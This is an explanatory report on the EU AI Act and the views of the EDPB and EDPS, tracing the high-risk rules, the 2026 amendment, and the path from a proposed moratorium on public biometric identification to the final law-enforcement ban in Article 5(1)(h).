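The Commission requested a formal opinion on 22 April 2021, the day after it published the proposal. Wiewiórowski and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replied on 18 June with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021*, which called the regulation necessary to guarantee people's fundamental rights. A year earlier, Wiewiórowski had considered extra rules unnecessary for people whose data AI systems process. The authorities did not discuss this change, but they welcomed the specific requirements for providers, who are not usually the controllers under the GDPR.

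They strongly welcomed the proposal's coverage of EU institutions. However, Article 2(4) excluded international law enforcement cooperation, and they feared this could let European authorities get around the rules by relying on high-risk systems run by other countries.

The EDPB and EDPS were more critical of the list of high-risk uses. They thought a fixed list could create a "black-and-white effect" and miss dangerous situations, and noted that this one left out AI that sets insurance premiums or assesses medical treatments. They also asked the lawmakers to clarify the exception for small-scale providers of credit-scoring systems. Some provisions still did not address risks to groups and society. The EDPB and EDPS called the proposal's lack of rights and remedies for the people affected a "blind spot".

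Wiewiórowski's position on DPIAs had also changed. The authorities now accepted that a list rather than a DPIA would decide what counted as high-risk under the AI law, and argued that listed systems should be presumed high-risk under the GDPR. The provider would first assess the general risks, and the organisation using the system would then carry out a DPIA for its particular circumstances. The authorities did not repeat his request for mandatory basic safeguards for all AI.

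The authorities asked for stricter checks on high-risk systems. The Commission would have let most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, while the authorities wanted independent assessors for high-risk AI generally. They also wanted compliance with data protection law to be a condition for the CE mark, the label showing that a product meets EU requirements. This was meant to prevent much the same conflict between AI rules and data protection law that Wiewiórowski had warned about in 2020. Both changes would have increased providers' costs, and providers cannot always know how customers will use their systems.

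The authorities also wanted to extend the ban on social scoring to private companies and to prohibit police systems that assess a person's risk of offending. They thought systems already on the market should have to comply after a transition period.

The EDPB and EDPS wanted national data protection authorities to enforce the AI law in each member state. These authorities already applied the GDPR to AI, and companies would have a single contact for both laws. This would have reduced the overlap between authorities, but also expanded the powers of the EDPB's own members. The EDPB and EDPS also wanted the planned European AI board to be more independent of the Commission, which would chair it. They welcomed the EDPS's new role, but found its powers unclear and warned that the EDPS would need much more money and staff.

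### Changes in the AI Act and the 2026 amendment

Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and met some of the requests the Commission had left out of its proposal. They extended the ban on social scoring to companies and added the pricing of life and health insurance to Annex III. They also introduced a fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27.

This assessment is much narrower than the one Wiewiórowski had proposed for every deployment. It applies only to certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and only to three groups of users: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe:

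- how they will use it, for how long and how often
- which people and groups it is likely to affect, and how it might harm them
- how humans will oversee it
- what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints

They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. If a DPIA already covers part of this, the new assessment complements it, so a bank, for example, does not have to repeat that work. Public authorities must also enter summaries of both assessments in an EU database. This partly meets Wiewiórowski's request for publication, though entries on policing and migration are not public.

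The EDPS kept the role of AI supervisor for EU institutions, under Articles 70 and 74. He can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches, three times the limits in the 2021 proposal. The Commission had also proposed to make him a member of the European AI board, but he is only an observer.

Parliament and the Council also let providers exempt some systems from the high-risk category. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk even though Annex III lists its use. Systems that profile people do not qualify, so the exemption would rarely help a provider of credit-scoring software. The exemption brought back some of the self-assessment that the Commission had rejected in 2021. As a safeguard, providers must document their reasoning and register the system.

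On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed removing this registration duty as part of its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments intended to simplify the Act. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) objected that this would significantly undermine accountability and encourage providers to claim undeserved exemptions. The Commission also wanted to make it easier to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The EDPB and EDPS wanted to allow this only in limited situations where the bias could have sufficiently serious effects. They supported EU-level regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop AI under official supervision, but wanted data protection authorities to take part directly.

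The EDPB and EDPS adopted their joint opinion on proposed changes to the AI Act on 20 January 2026, according to Pingen (2026) in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. They supported simplification in general, but not at the expense of fundamental rights. Pingen reported that they also opposed weakening the duty on companies and public bodies to ensure that their staff understand AI. They acknowledged the practical difficulties behind the planned delay to the high-risk rules, but asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

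Parliament and the Council still postponed the high-risk rules. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for uses listed in Annex III, originally due in August 2026, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants does not have to carry out the Article 27 assessment, though it still needs a DPIA under the GDPR.

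## Biometric identification in public spaces, from the moratorium call to the present law

The Commission had considered a temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces and dropped it months before Wiewiórowski called for a moratorium.

### The leaked draft of January 2020

A December 2019 draft of the White Paper reached the press in January 2020. In it, the Commission suggested that a future law could bar public and private bodies from using facial recognition in public spaces for a fixed period, "e.g. 3–5 years". The Commission would use that time to develop a sound method for assessing the technology's effects and managing its risks, according to Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'*. A ban could have disrupted plans in Germany, which wanted automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, and in France, which was planning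 a legal framework for adding it to video surveillance.

The Commission did not recommend the ban, even in this draft. It listed five regulatory options and preferred a combination of three, none of which included the ban. *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition* (Drozdiak, 2020) quotes the draft as saying that a ban "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology". Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas* reports that the Commission preferred to concentrate on fully implementing the GDPR. *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*, a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, cites one person familiar with the draft who said that the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed a ban, and another who said that the security community opposed it because it considered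 facial recognition a good tool.

The ban had disappeared by the draft of 21 January, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. The Commission consulted Wiewiórowski eight days later, so his informal comments did not influence its removal. He may have asked for a moratorium in those comments, but the Commission did not reinstate it.

### The White Paper's promise of a debate

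In the published White Paper, the Commission distinguished remote biometric identification from authentication. Authentication checks whether two samples come from the same person, as an automated passport gate does. A camera that checks every passer-by against a police watch list performs remote identification.

The European Commission proposed to treat remote biometric identification as high-risk in all cases, but not to stop it. It noted that EU law already prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people, with limited exceptions. Under the GDPR, the main exception is for a substantial public interest set out in EU or national law. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, the processing must be strictly necessary. The Commission promised "a broad European debate" on the circumstances, if any, that might justify remote identification in public places, and on common safeguards.

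Authorities and companies could therefore keep using the technology within existing law during the debate. Critics attacked the Commission for ruling out a moratorium on the day it published the White Paper, according to Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*.

### The moratorium in the Opinion

Wiewiórowski supported an EU-wide moratorium on deploying automated recognition of human features in public spaces while that debate took place. The leaked draft had covered only facial recognition, but he also included gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and "other biometric or behavioural signals". Under a moratorium on facial recognition alone, an operator could have switched to identifying people by the way they walk.

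This was a temporary halt, not a permanent ban. The EDPS set no end date but gave two purposes, which together describe when the halt could end:

- An informed and democratic debate could take place.
- The EU and its member states would have all the appropriate safeguards, including a comprehensive legal framework that guaranteed proportionality "for the specific use case".

The second condition is more demanding because lawmakers would have to justify each use of facial recognition, not just state that the technology is sometimes useful. They might conclude, for example, that searching for an abducted child is proportionate but recognising regular customers in a shop is not. Wiewiórowski did not say who would decide whether the conditions had been met, so the moratorium could have lasted much longer than the Commission's three to five years.

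The EDPS saw two separate problems with remote identification: it reveals who people are, and it processes their biometric data. Both can happen at a distance, on a large scale and sometimes in secret. Because people do not have to stop or cooperate, they may not notice the system. The EDPS also warned that operators often present such systems as experiments but could easily turn them into pervasive surveillance. He thought technologies with similar effects might need the same limits even if they did not use AI.

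These concerns apply even if the system makes no mistakes, because a perfectly accurate network of cameras would track people around a city better than an inaccurate one.

Wiewiórowski was also concerned about function creep, the reuse of a system for new purposes. During the pandemic, some people had proposed using recognition systems or other existing infrastructure to measure social distancing, detect masks or check temperatures. Some of these uses might fall outside the GDPR, but he thought they could still discourage people from exercising their freedoms. He raised a related concern about emotion detection, which can infer a person's feelings from their face without identifying them.

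He questioned whether the public wanted remote identification, citing a 2020 study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency in which over 80% of Europeans opposed sharing their facial data with authorities. That finding is a good reason to hold a debate, but it does not show that the same people would oppose using remote identification to search for a terrorist.

The EDPS set separate conditions for public authorities that use remote identification in a national emergency, such as a health crisis. The use would have to be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest and be based on EU or national law. It would also have to be transparent, accountable, proportionate, clearly limited in time and subject to specific safeguards, and it would have to respect human dignity and the essence of fundamental rights. He did not say whether emergencies would be exempt from the moratorium or whether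 these conditions would apply only after it ended.

In the same month, after claims that facial recognition was discriminatory, IBM voluntarily stopped developing and selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft voluntarily suspended sales to the police. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal in London found South Wales Police's facial recognition programme unlawful. There were no clear criteria for whom the police could put on the watch list or where they could use the cameras. Wiewiórowski wanted a legal framework to close gaps of this kind.

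### How the Commission weighed the options

About 28% of respondents to the White Paper consultation wanted a general ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, and 29% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone could use it. Another 15% would have allowed it only in certain cases and under conditions. Only 6% thought no further rules were necessary. Business respondents were more permissive than individual citizens, who were the most likely to call for a ban.

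The Commission explained its reasoning on biometrics in its impact assessment, under Option 2, which consisted of separate laws for particular uses. It rejected applying only the general requirements for trustworthy AI because that would leave room for arbitrary abuse. It also rejected a complete ban because that would prevent use in "duly justified limited cases", such as an imminent terrorist threat or clear evidence that one of a fixed list of serious crimes was likely to occur at a specific place and time.

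The Commission therefore proposed to ban some uses and restrict others. Any permitted system would need limits on who could be on the watch list, what events could justify its use, and where and for how long it could operate. The organisation using it would have to submit a data protection impact assessment to the data protection authority, which could object. The Commission chose Option 3+, which included additional safeguards for biometrics, but left the data protection authority's power to object out of the 2021 proposal. The proposal relied instead on authorisation by a court or another independent authority.

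### Article 5(1)(d) of the 2021 proposal

Article 5(1)(d) prohibited the police and other law enforcement authorities from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. The space had to be physical but could be privately owned, such as a shop or cinema. "Real-time" meant that the system captured, compared and identified people without a significant delay. Minor delays would not exempt a system from the ban, according to the recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*.

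The Commission considered live identification particularly intrusive because it could make people feel constantly watched and deter them from attending gatherings. The police would also have little chance to check a match before acting on it.

There were three exceptions:

- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack
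- the detection, location, identification or prosecution of someone suspected of one of 32 kinds of offence covered by the European Arrest Warrant, if the maximum sentence in that country was at least three years

A member state would first have to allow the exceptions in national law, and could choose only some of them or none. A court or independent administrative authority would then have to authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police could begin without authorisation but would have to seek it as soon as possible. Every use would need an appropriate database and limits in time and space.

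In *AI Act proposal*, a presentation to national officials, Gross (2021), a Commission official, explained that police with credible indications of a planned terrorist attack at a football match, for example, might activate biometric recognition at strategic points some hours beforehand. Gross also gave examples of uses that the ban did not cover. Police could still analyse selected recordings of a past incident, as they had after the G20 summit in Hamburg. The Danish football club Brøndby could still use live recognition outside its stadium to find people banned from matches, with safeguards agreed with the data protection authority. Both systems would be classed as high-risk and subject to data protection law.

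Public authorities could also use live identification for purposes other than law enforcement without the authorisation required by Article 5. The ban covered only the use of these systems, so companies could still sell them.

This was almost the reverse of Parliament's position in October 2020, which was to stop private companies from using remote identification in public and let public authorities use it under strict conditions. The Commission concentrated on the police because the GDPR already prohibited most private uses, while the Law Enforcement Directive allowed national law to authorise police use. However, a person walking past a camera faces much the same intrusion whoever operates it.

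### From a moratorium to a general ban

Wiewiórowski responded on 23 April 2021, two days after the Commission published its proposal. Pingen (2021) reported in *EDPS Comments on Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* that he welcomed the proposal's risk-based approach. But in a statement quoted by GRC World Forums, he regretted that the Commission had not addressed his "earlier calls for a moratorium". He wanted stricter rules for commercial, administrative and law enforcement uses. According to AI Business' *EU's data protection supervisor calls for ban on biometric surveillance in public*, he said that remote identification presented "extremely high risks of deep and non-democratic intrusion" into private life.

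In their joint opinion of June 2021, the EDPB and EDPS went further and called for a general ban with no end date. The ban would cover the same human features as the moratorium, in any context. They also wanted to ban large-scale remote identification online.

The authorities did not mention the moratorium in this part of the opinion or explain why they no longer considered it enough. The proposal itself was probably the reason. In 2020, Wiewiórowski had wanted deployment to wait for a legal framework that guaranteed proportionality. The Commission had now drafted a framework, but the authorities could not see how large-scale identification would meet the tests of necessity and proportionality. Waiting for the framework's adoption would not help if it could not make the technology proportionate. The joint opinion also represented the national authorities' views, so the change was not Wiewiórowski's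 alone.

The EDPB and EDPS made several arguments against Article 5(1)(d) of the proposal. A system can identify thousands of people in a few hours, so delaying identification does not necessarily make it less intrusive. Identifying protesters from recordings could deter people from joining future demonstrations. Private security systems threaten the same rights as police systems. The authorities also predicted that, despite the proposal's limits, there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running the cameras continuously.

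Their central objection was that searching a crowd for a few suspects means processing the biometric data of everyone else in it. Suppose a station scans 100,000 passengers a day to find ten suspects. Even if the system makes no mistakes, it processes the biometric data of 99,990 people whom the police are not looking for. If it wrongly matches one passenger in a thousand, it produces about 100 false alarms a day.

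### The case for limited police use

Supporters of police use could argue for narrow exceptions without defending routine scanning of every station. France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark told the Commission that remote identification might be justified for important public security reasons, under strict legal conditions. The legal scholar Gikay also argued against a complete ban in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*. When a child has been abducted, searching recordings later may be too slow. A complete ban would rule out live identification even if a court considered it necessary and limited it to one place for one afternoon.

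Xabier Lareo of the EDPS warned in Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed* that once authorities have the infrastructure for exceptions such as finding missing children or preventing terrorist attacks, they may extend it to other purposes. He also questioned how an operator could inform everyone who passes through a public space.

The risk of function creep is greatest for permanent cameras. Mobile equipment that police remove after each authorised search would reduce that risk, though not for the people scanned during the search. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether courts and legislatures can keep the exceptions narrow over many years. The EDPB and EDPS doubted this, while the Commission relied on prior authorisation and national law.

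### Parliament's position and the final ban

Parliament moved much closer to the data protection authorities' position in 2023. On 11 May, its civil liberties and internal market committees voted to ban both live and later identification, according to The Good Lobby's *Biometric mass surveillance*. The committees would still have let police search recordings in serious criminal cases with a court's authorisation. In June, the full Parliament supported a ban on live identification without the Commission's three exceptions.

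Member states wanted to keep exceptions for the police. By November, Parliament was considering limited live use in exchange for concessions elsewhere in the law, as Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported. In December, after three days of negotiations, Parliament and the Council reached a deal that kept the exceptions.

The ban is now in Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act. It still covers only live identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, and member states still choose whether to allow the exceptions. But Parliament and the Council narrowed some of the exceptions. A terrorist threat must be "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable", and the maximum sentence for a suspected offence must be at least four years instead of three, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. Parliament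 and the Council also replaced the 32 kinds of offence with a shorter list in Annex II.

The procedure is stricter too. Before using a system, police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and normally register the system in an EU database. The authorising body's decision is binding, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*. In an emergency, police must request authorisation within 24 hours of starting. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results, according to the recitals reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. No decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person may be based solely on the system's output.

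These safeguards address part of Wiewiórowski's second condition for ending the moratorium, a legal framework for specific uses. They do not cover live identification by companies, or by public bodies for purposes other than law enforcement, which remains subject to data protection law and the Act's high-risk rules. Member states can extend the ban to these users or remove the police exceptions entirely, as EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* advised campaigners.

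### Recorded footage and emotion recognition

The Act treats identification from recordings as high-risk. Under Article 26(10), police who use it to search for a suspect or convicted person must obtain authorisation from a court or administrative authority in advance, or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They must document each use, and may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person. Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, so these rules will not apply until 2 December 2027.

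Parliament and the Council also went beyond the Commission's 2021 proposal on emotion recognition, which was mainly a duty to inform people. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police and shops may still use it if they comply with the rest of the Act and data protection law. The EDPB and EDPS had wanted to ban it almost everywhere, with exceptions such as health and research.

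The Act partly meets two of the authorities' other requests. It bans systems that use biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work. It also bans the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, but it does not ban all remote identification online.

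The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 welcomed some of the bans but considered these limits inadequate. It wanted a complete ban on emotion recognition, and argued that banning only live identification in public spaces would not sufficiently protect fundamental rights.

### The ban in force

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, more than four and a half years after Wiewiórowski called for a moratorium. The maximum fine for companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to myctrl.tools' *Real-time Remote Biometric ID*. The ban is aimed at the police, but member states decide whether public authorities can be fined.

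The Commission published non-binding guidelines on the Act's bans in February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example of a banned practice in which police install mobile cameras with facial recognition in a shopping centre to look for wanted people. Police could do this lawfully only if the search fell under one of the exceptions, national law allowed it and they had the necessary authorisation.

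In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march was a minor offence punishable by a fine, far below the Act's four-year threshold. Scanning the crowd live to find offenders would therefore breach Article 5(1)(h). But if police photographed the march and searched the pictures after a significant delay, that article would not apply, and the Act's rules on recorded footage were not yet in force. The Act counts short delays as real-time but does not specify how long a significant delay is.
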